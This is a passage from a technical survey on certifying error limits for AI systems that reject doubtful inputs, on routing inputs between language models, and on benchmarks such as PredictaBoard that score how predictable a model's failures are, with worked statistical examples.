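Fixed-sequence testing goes through the thresholds in a set order, usually from strictest to most lenient. It tests each one at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. It can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes. The probability of that is at most $\delta$, so the procedure needs no correction for the number of thresholds.

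Both versions assume independent calibration inputs from the same distribution as later ones, and promise that the chosen threshold's selective risk is at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Suppose an operator has 1,000 calibration inputs, a 5 percent limit and $\delta=0.05$, and lists four thresholds:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
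| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.002 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | 0.016 |
| 0.85 | 400 | 14 | 3.5% | 0.099 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 24 | 4.8% | 0.47 |

An operator who looked only at the observed risk would choose a threshold of 0.80 and accept half of the inputs. Fixed-sequence testing stops at 0.85, so the lowest threshold it certifies is 0.90, which accepts 30 percent of the inputs. Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0125, so it certifies only 0.95, which accepts 20 percent.

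The result of a fixed-sequence search depends heavily on the order of the thresholds. In this example, if the first threshold accepts fewer than 59 inputs, it fails the test even with no errors, and the search ends with nothing certified. The operator should use separate data to choose a first threshold that will accept enough inputs. A single failure on a high-confidence input can also end the search before it reaches a more lenient threshold that would have passed. Starting the search at several points reduces this risk, but the operator then has to divide $\delta$ among the starting points.

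### Limiting the average error

Conformal risk control gives an average guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a loss that can only fall or stay the same as the policy becomes more cautious. An operator can meet this condition by counting a loss of 1 for each input that is both accepted and wrong, and 0 for every other input, since a higher threshold never adds to the accepted errors. The algorithm then chooses the lowest threshold for which

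$$\frac{N_{\text{wrong accepted}}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next input will be accepted and wrong. The probability of this is at most $\alpha$, averaged over calibration sets and new inputs, as long as the inputs are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that the order of the inputs carries no information, which is a slightly weaker assumption than independence.

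With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5 percent limit, this method allows up to 49 errors among the accepted inputs. A threshold of 0.70 would pass if it accepted 600 inputs and 49 of them were wrong, which is an observed selective risk of 8.2 percent.

Results for a medical imaging task show how much a single calibration can differ from the average. The researchers set a 10 percent limit on the share of tumour pixels missed and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45 percent of the splits exceeded the limit. Some of this variation arose because each split had only 781 test images.

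The original algorithm doesn't work for selective risk because selective risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. The paper proves that for such losses the actual risk can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. One fix is to give each input the highest loss it has at the current threshold or any stricter one. This keeps the guarantee but can be very cautious. Smoothing out the rises in the average risk curve is less cautious, but the guarantee then holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes.

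*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a more direct method, which assigns a loss of 1 to an accepted wrong answer, 0 to an accepted right answer and $\alpha$ to a rejected input. The average loss is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The operator chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the average loss within a slightly stricter limit, $\alpha-\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how much including one particular input in the calibration set changes the loss. A predictor that ranks inputs well usually has a small $\beta$. The method guarantees that at most a share $\alpha$ of accepted answers, pooled over many calibrations, will be wrong.

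On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a required accuracy of 90 percent, the estimated $\beta$ was only 0.006. Accuracy was slightly below 90 percent without the correction and slightly above with it. The Learn then Test procedure, with $\delta=0.1$, was much more conservative, as expected, because its guarantee applies to each calibration rather than to the average over calibrations. The operator has to estimate $\beta$ by resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves it to future work to prove that this estimate is reliable.

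### Selecting from a batch

Conformal selection suits an operator who has a batch of inputs waiting and wants to choose which ones to accept. Jin and Candès limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of failures among the selected inputs. For success predictions, a version of their method works as follows:

1. For each new input, count the calibration failures with a prediction at least as high. Add 1 and divide by $n+1$ to get its p-value.
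2. Sort the $m$ new inputs by p-value, from lowest to highest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accept the first $k$ inputs. This step is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once.

The method keeps the false discovery rate at or below $\alpha$ if the calibration inputs and the new inputs are exchangeable and the predictor was trained on other data. This holds even though the p-values depend on each other through the shared calibration set.

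In the earlier example, 24 calibration failures had predictions of at least 0.80. If 500 of 1,000 new inputs have predictions that high, their p-values are at most $25/1001$, which is just below $0.05\times500/1000$. The method therefore accepts all 500, or half the batch, whereas fixed-sequence testing had a coverage of 30 percent. It can accept more because its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and batches.

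A batch in which the method accepts nothing counts as having no errors. If the method accepted nothing in half of the batches and 10 percent of the accepted answers in the others were wrong, the false discovery rate would be 5 percent. An operator therefore also needs to know how often the method accepts anything.

The guarantee also depends on the p-value cutoff, as *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) points out. If the operator accepted every input with a p-value below 0.05, the method would limit only the chance that an input is accepted and the system also fails on it.

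### Choosing a method

| Method | Error rate it limits | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Selective risk | With confidence $1-\delta$ |
| Learn then Test | Selective risk | With confidence $1-\delta$ |
| Conformal risk control | Share of all inputs accepted and wrong | On average |
| Conformal risk control with the 2026 correction | Selective risk | On average |
| Conformal selection | Share of failures among those selected | On average over batches |

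When a wrong answer is dangerous, Learn then Test is usually the best choice, because the operator will use one threshold from one calibration, and a guarantee that holds only on average over calibrations is of little use. Methods with an average guarantee are reasonable when errors do little harm and the operator recalibrates often, so that good and bad thresholds can balance out. Conformal selection can't decide on inputs one at a time as they arrive, because its threshold depends on the whole batch.

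### What a certificate costs: a test on database queries

*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) tested a guarantee of this kind on the language model GPT-4o-mini, which wrote queries in SQL, a database language, to answer 800 questions about eight databases. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as one written by a person, and 45 percent did. The predictor combined several signals, including other language models' judgments of each query.

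Richardson first chose thresholds on half of the questions with no statistical correction and tested them on the other half:

| Target risk | Questions answered | Risk on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 27% | 24% |
| 40% | 58% | 38% |

He then tested a list of thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, at 90 percent confidence. The tests certified a threshold only for the 40 percent limit. With that threshold, the system answered 16 percent of the questions, with an observed risk of 22 percent. With the uncorrected threshold for the same limit, it had answered more than three times as many.

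The stricter targets failed mainly because the system answered too few questions. At the 20 percent target, it answered about 36 of the 400 questions in the second half and got about 5 wrong. If the true risk were exactly 20 percent, a result this good would occur about a quarter of the time, so even a single threshold fixed in advance would not have passed. Agreement between repeated samples from the model did worse, with no threshold meeting even the 40 percent target.

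Richardson treats the uncorrected results as the practical ones and the certificate as a conservative lower bound on what the predictor can do. That is reasonable for an analyst who will check the queries anyway. But the 38 percent risk at the loosest target is estimated from about 232 answers, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the true risk could easily exceed 40 percent. An operator who has promised to stay within the limit needs the certificate or a better system. According to Richardson, certifying more questions would probably require a more accurate query writer or more calibration data.

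### When the guarantee no longer applies

All of these methods assume that new inputs resemble the calibration inputs. A change in the mix of inputs can raise the risk even if the system, predictor and threshold stay the same. Suppose the system gets 1 percent of accepted easy questions wrong and 11 percent of accepted hard ones. If 90 percent of the accepted calibration questions were easy, the selective risk was 2 percent. If accepted questions are later half easy and half hard, it rises to 6 percent.

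The predictor can also get worse on unfamiliar inputs. Richardson trained several verifiers to recognise correct queries. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on databases seen in training, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on unseen ones. A threshold certified on familiar databases would have no guaranteed error rate on a new one.

An update to the system also ends the guarantee, because the new version may fail on different inputs even if it is more accurate overall. Lamb and colleagues list what must stay fixed for their certificates, which limit the average error of a model that judges another model's outputs. For the model being judged, the list includes its weights, the way it generates text, its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the distribution of users' prompts. A change that alters the distribution of its outputs requires a new certificate. The same list, plus the predictor's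 version, is a good guide to what must stay fixed for a rejection threshold.

A guarantee on the overall error rate of accepted inputs doesn't cover each subgroup separately. In the example with easy and hard questions, people who asked only hard ones had an 11 percent risk from the start. The operator can certify a separate threshold for each group, but this takes much more data. With ten groups, to be 95 percent confident that all ten thresholds keep the error rate at or below 1 percent, the operator needs at least 528 accepted inputs without an error from each group.

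The guarantee also applies only to errors as recorded in the labels. If the grader is lenient, the true risk can exceed the certified limit. A grader that marks right answers wrong creates a minimum measured error rate, which may make a strict limit impossible to certify.

### What monitoring can repair

An operator can check a threshold in use by grading a random sample of the accepted answers and recomputing the binomial bound. This can detect new kinds of input and changes in the system. It can also find grading errors if the reviewers are more careful than the original grader.

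Such audits are slow when the limit is strict. Suppose a system gives 1,000 accepted answers a day and reviewers check 10 of them. They need 30 days to collect the 299 error-free answers that would confirm a 1 percent limit. If the true risk has risen to 5 percent, about 50 wrong answers go out every day and the reviewers find about one every two days, so wrong answers may cause harm before the reviewers notice the problem.

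Repeated audits also need a correction, because an operator who computes a new 95 percent bound every month will probably get a wrong one eventually. A simple correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of planned audits.

The operator can detect some changes without grading answers. If the share of accepted inputs suddenly rises from 30 to 45 percent, the inputs or the predictor has probably changed, and the operator can raise the threshold or stop accepting answers while reviewers investigate. But if the system starts failing on inputs that look the same as before, the predictions may not change, and the operator can find the problem only by grading answers.

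If only the mix of inputs has changed, the operator may be able to reuse the old calibration data by giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend conformal risk control to such changes. The operator must know or estimate the new mix, and the system must still fail as often as before on each kind of input. Otherwise the operator needs fresh labels and a new calibration.

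Auditing accepted answers can reveal that a threshold is too low. To find out whether the threshold can safely be lowered, the operator also has to run the system on a random sample of rejected inputs and grade the answers without acting on them.

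## Scoring predictors that route inputs between systems

To route an input, an operator needs to know how much more likely one system is to succeed on it than another, whereas rejecting doubtful inputs only requires knowing how likely one system is to succeed. Good predictions for each system don't help with routing if the same inputs are hard for all of them.

Suppose two systems each succeed on 90 percent of easy inputs and 30 percent of hard ones, and half of the inputs are easy. A predictor that assigns each input the success rate for its difficulty is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.81 for each system. But both systems have the same chance of success on every input, so accuracy is 60 percent however the inputs are divided between them, and routing by this predictor does not improve it.

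Suppose that half of the inputs are history questions and half are chemistry questions. System A succeeds on 70 percent of the history questions and 50 percent of the chemistry questions, and system B does the reverse. A predictor that knows only the topic has an AUROC of 0.60 for each system, yet routing by topic raises accuracy from 60 to 70 percent. AUROC does not measure this gain because it compares different inputs given to one system, while a router compares different systems on the same input.

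A router's choice matters only where the systems' results differ. With two systems, its accuracy is the share of inputs on which both succeed, plus the share on which only one succeeds multiplied by how often the router picks the successful system on those inputs. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, counted how often results differed among 11 large models. Every model was correct on 24 percent of the questions, and every model failed on another 14 percent, so the choice of model mattered on the remaining 62 percent.

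### When to call the dearer system

The routing rule from the first section picks the system with the largest $V\hat p-c$, where $V$ is the value of a correct answer. With two systems, the operator should therefore call the strong one when

$$\hat p_{\text{strong}}-\hat p_{\text{cheap}}>\frac{c_{\text{strong}}-c_{\text{cheap}}}{V}.$$

If the strong system costs 3 cents more per input than the weak one, routing an input to it is worthwhile only when its predicted probability of success is sufficiently higher. The difference must exceed 0.30 if a correct answer is worth 10 cents, but only 0.06 if it is worth 50 cents.

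Some routers predict only whether the cheap system will fail. In *R2V Agent*, Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) built one for agents that can hand single steps to a larger model. The router hands over a step when the small model's predicted chance of failure reaches the difference in cost between the models divided by the penalty for failing. This is the rule above with the strong system's success probability set to 1. The training labels record only whether the small model failed, so the router will also call the larger model on tasks that neither can solve. That does little harm on TextWorld, a set of simulated household tasks where the larger model succeeded 98.2 percent of the time, but it would waste a lot of money on tasks that both models often fail.

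### How one system's miscalibration misdirects inputs

Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents, the cheap system costs 1 cent per input and the strong one costs 4. Using the strong system is then worthwhile only when its probability of success is more than 0.15 higher than the cheap system's. Suppose also that the predictions for the strong system are exact, but those for the cheap system vary too little from input to input.

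| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong system's success probability | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Cheap system's success probability | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| True lead of the strong system | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Prediction for the cheap system | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Predicted lead of the strong system | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The router should send easy inputs to the cheap system and hard inputs to the strong one, but it does the exact opposite. The faulty predictions have the right order, so the cheap system's AUROC is unaffected. Their average is also right, at 0.60. With half of the inputs easy, the results are:

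| Policy | Accuracy | Mean cost in cents | Net value in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | 60% | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Always strong | 82.5% | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Random half to each | 71.25% | 2.5 | 11.75 |
| Router with exact predictions | 80% | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Router with the faulty predictions | 62.5% | 2.5 | 10.0 |

The misdirected router is worse than using either system alone. Recalibrating the cheap system's predictions would fix it completely.

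The size of the calibration errors also limits how much a router can lose. Hemadri and colleagues prove that their router's excess cost is at most the failure penalty times the mean absolute calibration error. With two predictions, the same argument gives a limit of $V$ times the sum of both systems' mean absolute errors. In the example, the limit is $20\times0.26=5.2$ cents, and the actual loss is 3.5 cents. If both predictions are too high by the same amount, the errors cancel and the router loses nothing.

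Varshney and colleagues report calibration-sensitive and ranking scores next to routed accuracy. The table covers the 11 large models, using questions and graded answers from *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The router ignored cost and always chose the model with the highest prediction.

| Predictor | Mean AUROC | Mean Brier score | Routed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using another model's activations | 0.856 | 0.151 | 76.1% |
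| One text-based network for all models | 0.804 | 0.176 | 73.5% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.794 | 0.178 | 72.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.789 | 0.181 | 71.0% |
| GraphRouter | 0.787 | 0.184 | 69.8% |
| A separate text-based network per model | 0.800 | 0.187 | 68.0% |

Ranking the predictors by Brier score gives the same order as ranking them by routed accuracy. The separate networks had the third-best AUROC but the worst routed accuracy, possibly because their predictions for different models weren't on the same scale. But the Brier score isn't a reliable substitute for testing the router. On a pool of 20 small models, GraphRouter and nearest neighbours had the same mean Brier score, but their routed accuracies were 70.6 and 73.4 percent.

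### Accuracy-cost curves, regret and the gap closed

An accuracy-cost curve shows how a router performs for operators who value correct answers differently. The evaluator varies $V$, the value of a correct answer, runs the router at each setting, and plots accuracy against mean cost. In the example, a router with exact predictions produces three points. It sends every input to the cheap system if a correct answer is worth less than 7.5 cents, every input to the strong system if it is worth more than 60 cents, and some inputs to each system at values in between.

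The plot should also show each system on its own and the straight line between them, since an operator can reach any point on that line by routing at random. At a cost of 2.5 cents, the line is at 71.25 percent accuracy, well below the router with exact predictions and well above the misdirected one.

Varshney and colleagues summarize the curve of accuracy against cost by its area, after rescaling both axes, and subtract the area that the single models achieve without a router. Li and colleagues instead report the largest gain in accuracy over the best single model and the largest cost saving at no loss of accuracy. Both of these numbers will be too favorable if the evaluator chooses the router's settings on the test data. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* chose a setting that matched the strongest model's accuracy to within 0.1 percentage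 points on validation data. On the test data, the router saved 22.9 percent of the cost but solved 85.5 percent of the problems, 0.4 points below the strongest model's 85.9 percent.

Regret is the value of the best available choice for an input minus the value of the router's choice, averaged over inputs. If the evaluator ignores costs and uses recorded outcomes, an input has a regret of 1 when the chosen system failed and another succeeded, and 0 otherwise. A router that always makes the best choice by this standard is called an oracle. The share of the gap closed places the router between the best single system and the oracle:

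$$\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{router}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{best single}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{oracle}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{best single}}}.$$

The share is negative if the router does worse than the best single system. The share also depends on how the evaluator picks that system. Li and colleagues pick it in hindsight, which makes it harder to beat than a system chosen on training data.

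### Why the oracle is too high

Most evaluators run every system once on each input and give the oracle credit if any system succeeded. Suppose two systems each succeed independently half the time on every input. The oracle's accuracy is then 75 percent, because at least one system succeeds on that share of the inputs. But no router that chooses one system before the run can exceed 50 percent. With ten such systems, the oracle would reach 99.9 percent and the router's limit would still be 50 percent.

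Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (2016), described this bias for programs that solve search problems with some randomness. They argued that it helps explain why methods for choosing a program fell so far short of the oracle. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) takes up the problem for language models, and a follow-up report, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), gives the two quantities that evaluators need to separate. With $s_{im}$ for the success probability of system $m$ on input $i$, they are

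$$\text{best choice of one system}=\max_m s_{im},\qquad
\text{any system succeeds}=1-\prod_m(1-s_{im}).$$

The product assumes that the systems' runs are independent. An operator can get the difference between the two only by running several systems and having a way to recognise the correct answer.

The fair ceiling for a router is the average of $\max_m s_{im}$ over inputs, which *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls the true oracle value. Estimating it takes repeated runs. With only a few, the estimate is too high, because the system that looks best on an input often does so by chance. For the two systems that succeed half the time, taking the higher observed success rate gives an average estimate of 75 percent with one run each, 62 percent with five and 54 percent with 50.

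Choosing the system on half of the runs and scoring it on the other half removes this bias. In the example, the estimate would then be 50 percent on average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applied this check to a different choice, how many answers to sample for each science problem. An oracle that picked the best number for each problem seemed to add 14 percentage points for one model and 17 for another. Scoring on separate samples lowered these estimates by 2.2 and 2.6 points. Split-half estimates tend to be too low when there are few runs, because the evaluator will sometimes choose the wrong system. Reporting the split-half and original estimates as a range is therefore useful.

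### How much of the gap a router can close

An oracle can also benefit from successes that no one could predict from the input, and repeated runs can't correct for this. If eight systems guess independently on questions with four options, at least one is right 90 percent of the time, even if each system would give the same answer on every run.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, therefore separate three gains over the best single system:

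- The oracle's gain, which uses the recorded outcomes.
- The largest gain possible for a router that observes only a stated signal, such as the prompt.
- The gain of a particular trained router on new inputs.

The best possible router using signal $Z$ has an accuracy of $\operatorname{mean}\big[\max_m P(\text{system } m \text{ succeeds}\mid Z)\big]$, which is never higher than the oracle's. Nobody can compute this for full prompts, because each prompt is different. But an evaluator can estimate it for a simple signal such as topic by finding the best system for each topic.

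Shihab and colleagues also correct the confidence interval for the oracle's gain, because a standard paired interval assumes the evaluator knew the best single system in advance. They compute exact intervals for the oracle and for every system, using stricter confidence levels to account for the number of systems. The lower limit on the gain is the oracle's lower limit minus the highest upper limit of any system.

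They tested eight small models, with 200 to 300 questions from each of four datasets. All numbers are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset | Best single model | Oracle | Oracle's gain, with 95% interval | Best router's gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 87.3 | 97.0 | 9.7 (1.6 to 18.1) | 1.4 | 14.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7 | 93.7 | 28.0 (16.2 to 39.3) | 2.6 | 9.3 |
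| GSM8K (mathematics) | 66.0 | 86.0 | 20.0 (4.1 to 35.6) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| MMLU (exams) | 60.7 | 91.3 | 30.7 (18.1 to 42.6) | 2.3 | 7.6 |

The oracle's gain is clearly positive on every dataset, but three of the four use four-option questions, so some of it probably comes from guessing. The best router's gain is only three to eight questions per dataset. Shihab and colleagues write that strong routers beat the best single model, but their intervals for the best of 11 policies start at zero on all four datasets. The upper limits are between 12 and 21 points, so these data don't rule out a useful gain.

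Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, propose checking whether a benchmark gives a router anything to learn before comparing routers on it. They used graded answers from 66 models on four benchmarks. Their basic router predicted each model's score from the prompt text and chose the model with the highest predicted score.

| Benchmark | Best single model's score | Median share of models tied for best | Share of gap closed |
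|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.722 | 36% | 8.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.803 | 55% | −13.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exams) | 0.903 | 76% | −14.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.951 | 88% | −32.4% |

The oracle's gain was almost the same on Omni-MATH and GPQA, at 0.200 and 0.193, but the router beat the best single model only on Omni-MATH. One difference is that 8.4 percent of Omni-MATH prompts had a single best model, compared with 1.1 percent on GPQA. When many models tie, scoring a router by how often it picks the winner is misleading. If 30 models answer correctly and the evaluator labels one of them the winner at random, a router that picks any of the 30 has no regret, but its expected score is only 1/30.

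Even the Omni-MATH result is uncertain. Lu and colleagues first tested it on 30 random splits of the data, but the splits weren't independent because they reused the same prompts. When they analysed individual prompts instead and corrected for nine comparisons, the p-value was 0.09, and they downgraded the claim. They withdrew another claim, about simplifying the text features on MMLU-Pro, because its interval included zero.

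The choice of systems can also distort the share of the gap closed. Lu and colleagues compared two ways of picking eight models for Omni-MATH: by the variety of their strengths and by average score. The varied group closed more of the gap to its own oracle, but its regret against the oracle for all 66 models was 0.08 higher than the high-scoring group's because it contained weaker models. An evaluator should therefore report the router's actual accuracy and use the same oracle for every group of systems.

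### Why most routing methods perform alike

LLMRouterBench reports over 400,000 graded answers from 33 models on 21 datasets. Li and colleagues used them to compare ten routing methods under the same conditions. On 20 models with about 7 billion parameters each, the best single model averaged 68.0 percent. The four leading methods scored between 70.3 and 71.9 percent, but another scored 61.3 percent, below the best single model. The oracle scored 91.6 percent, so the best method closed about 17 percent of the gap between the best single model and the oracle.

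The methods seem to perform alike because they all learn roughly the same thing, which is which models are good at which subjects. The top method mostly groups similar questions and uses the best model for each group, without training a neural network. Using much weaker models to turn questions into numerical features made little difference. Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight gave 73.1 percent, only slightly better than the leading methods.

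Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to questions that few models got right. When at most three models were right, two leading methods chose a correct model only 23 to 25 percent of the time, while a random choice would succeed at most 15 percent of the time. Some of these rare correct answers were probably lucky guesses that no router could have predicted.

Some methods were more useful when routing between 13 larger models. The best results were a 4 percent relative gain in accuracy over GPT-5 and a 31.7 percent saving at equal accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial router, was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different set of models.

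*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found the same pattern with 21 methods on five benchmarks. More training data and larger text models helped only modestly, and the paper suggests that routers may need evidence from an attempt at the task, such as part of an answer. Varshney and colleagues' results suggest that routers could still get more information from the prompt alone. Their activation-based predictor also works before any model answers, and at its best closed 46 percent of the gap between the best single model and the oracle.

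### What recalibration added in ten languages

The multilingual study tested whether success predictions transfer between languages well enough for routing. It used 3,000 mathematics problems in ten languages and eight model configurations, with five answers to each problem. Each configuration had its own linear predictor, which took the activations of one small model, Qwen3-4B, as input.

The researchers trained one set of predictors on English problems and another on the same number of problems spread across all ten languages. They also recalibrated the English-trained predictors with Platt scaling, separately for each configuration, using validation problems in the other nine languages. The table gives the prediction scores for those nine languages and the routing results for all ten.

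| Router | Mean AUROC | Mean Brier score | Problems solved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.684 | 0.181 | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| Trained on English, recalibrated | 0.684 | 0.169 | 85.0% | 10.8% |
| Trained on ten languages | 0.734 | 0.152 | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| Always the strongest configuration | | | 85.9% | 0% |

Recalibration did not change the ranking of problems for each configuration, but it made predictions more comparable between configurations, which raised the share of problems solved by 4.2 percentage points. The larger saving before recalibration was a mistake, because these routers gave cost no weight and used cheaper configurations only when they predicted a higher chance of success.

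Over a range of cost weights, recalibration removed 26 percent (interval 10 to 39 percent) of the difference in regret between the English-trained and ten-language routers. The rest of the ten-language router's advantage came from training on more languages, which also improved the ranking.

The ten-language router's lead of 0.7 points over the strongest configuration could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for the router's accuracy runs from 84.8 to 88.3 percent. The router may also have learned little beyond the language of the problem. The strongest configuration was GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, but Qwen3.5-9B did better in English, Chinese, Russian and Swahili. Choosing the better of these two for each language in hindsight would have solved 86.6 percent of the problems and saved about 13 percent at the study's average costs, which almost exactly matches the router's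 results.

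## Choosing an AI system by how predictable its failures are

Routing requires several systems to be available at once. An operator who can run only one system has to choose it in advance, and the more accurate one isn't always the better choice.

Suppose system X is 90 percent accurate, but nobody can predict which inputs it will fail on. System Y is only 80 percent accurate, but a predictor marks 75 percent of the inputs as safe, and Y gets 2 percent of those wrong. Out of 100 inputs, Y makes 1.5 errors on the 75 marked safe and 18.5 on the other 25, where its error rate is 74 percent.

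With a 5 percent error tolerance, X can't answer any inputs, because any set chosen in advance has an expected error rate of 10 percent. Y can answer at least 75 percent of the inputs. With a 10 percent tolerance, X can answer all inputs. Out of every 100 inputs, Y can answer the 75 safe ones and about 9 of the doubtful ones before it reaches the limit, so its coverage is about 84 percent.

Net benefit gives a similar result. If a right answer scores 1, a rejected input 0 and a wrong answer $-k$, the average score per input is $0.9-0.1k$ for X and $0.735-0.015k$ for Y, with Y answering only the inputs marked safe. X is better when $k$ is below about 1.9, and Y is better above that.

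The choice also depends on whether anyone checks the answers. X succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues write that such an agent may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### How PredictaBoard scores a system and its predictor together

PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark, ranks pairs made up of a language model and a predictor of its success. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose pairs because ranking models by accuracy alone ignores whether anyone can foresee their errors, and ranking by prediction quality alone would give first place to a model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable.

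A competitor can improve the score of a model and its predictor by building a better predictor, training a model whose failures follow clearer patterns, or developing both together. The predictor may use the model's activations on the prompt but not the model's output. Pacchiardi and colleagues give three reasons for this rule: the predictor can't rely indirectly on the correct answers, the model can't manipulate a predictor that never sees its output, and the operator avoids paying for runs that would predictably fail.

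The benchmark supplies graded answers from 41 models, so researchers can test a new predictor without running any of them. Thirty-eight are open models, with results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and the other three are versions of GPT-4o. The questions come from two collections:

- MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, provides 11,383 inputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues divided them at random into fixed training, validation and test sets.
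- BIG-Bench Hard provides 5,761 inputs from a different set of reasoning tasks. Predictors trained on MMLU-Pro face these as unfamiliar data. Results for the GPT-4o versions weren't available here.

The baseline predictors use only the question's text. Pacchiardi and colleagues turned each question into numbers in four ways: with an OpenAI embedding model, with two older kinds of word embedding, and by counting short sequences of words. They combined each of these with three classifiers: two versions of logistic regression and XGBoost, which uses decision trees. This gave 12 predictors for each of 41 models, or 492 pairs of model and predictor. They also trained small language models to predict success, but these did worse than the others.

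PredictaBoard reports each model's accuracy and each predictor's AUROC, Brier score and Winkler's score. For each model-predictor pair, it reports coverage at error tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

### What the 492 pairs showed

Most predictors were slightly better or worse than chance on new MMLU-Pro questions. A few were clearly better, with an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler's score near 0.15. None of the ways of representing the questions was consistently best. XGBoost had the worst Winkler's scores, which suggests poor calibration.

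Coverage was fairly good at a 20 percent tolerance, much lower at 10 percent, and close to zero for every predictor below 5 percent. The best model was 75 percent accurate, so at a 20 percent tolerance its predictor had to find only a few of the failures.

The calculation in the next table shows why coverage falls so fast. It assumes that the system is 75 percent accurate and that the predictor's scores for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width.

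| Error tolerance | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.70 | Coverage with an AUROC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 24% | 67% |
| 5% | 3% | 42% |
| 1% | almost 0% | 8% |

The predictor with an AUROC of 0.70 is useful at a 20 percent tolerance but nearly useless at 5 percent. Raising the AUROC to 0.85 adds 10 percentage points of coverage at the loosest tolerance and 39 points at 5 percent. Better predictors therefore help operators most when they can tolerate few errors, although an operator using the better one here would still reject over 90 percent of inputs at a 1 percent tolerance.

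The ranking of the pairs changed with the tolerance. Pacchiardi and colleagues show two pairs whose curves cross, so that one has higher coverage at a 20 percent tolerance and the other at 10 percent.

Results on BIG-Bench Hard were worse, especially for calibration, and different pairs performed best. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the best pairs on familiar questions may not generalize best. Some of the change also occurred because the best pair at a 20 percent tolerance on MMLU-Pro used GPT-4o, which wasn't tested on BIG-Bench Hard.

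### Whether more accurate models were more predictable

Across the 492 pairs, AUROC and accuracy were positively correlated. All the predictors with high AUROCs belonged to accurate models, but some accurate models had no good predictor. Among the pairs where both AUROC and accuracy were high, the correlation was negative, so a buyer choosing among strong models can't assume that the most accurate one is also the most predictable.

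For the weak models, no predictor beat a constant prediction on Winkler's score, and the predictors with the most detailed information about the question did worst. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that these predictors overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training data, and that the models are inherently hard to predict. Guessing probably explains much of the difficulty. MMLU-Pro questions typically have ten options, so a model that knows very little still gets about one in ten right, and no predictor can tell from the question which guesses will be lucky.

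For the pair with GPT-4o, the five failures with the highest predicted success were on short questions from several subjects, many of them seemingly straightforward. The five successes with the lowest predictions were on very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. The predictor had apparently learned that long questions in certain subjects are hard. This is reasonable, but it can't identify an unexpected failure on an easy-looking question, which is the kind a user is least likely to catch.

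People may not be much better at predicting when an AI system will succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an online challenge in which people only marginally beat random guessing at predicting GPT-4's successes, and a study in which people overestimated how well models would do after seeing some of the models' earlier answers. An operator without an automatic predictor in effect relies on this kind of judgment.

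### Later predictors

PredictaBoard's results cover models from 2024 and earlier, paired with simple predictors. Later predictors have had higher AUROCs. A predictor using Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings averaged 0.84 on new questions for a group of models that included GPT-4o and o1. Varshney and colleagues' activation-based predictor averaged 0.86 across 11 large models.

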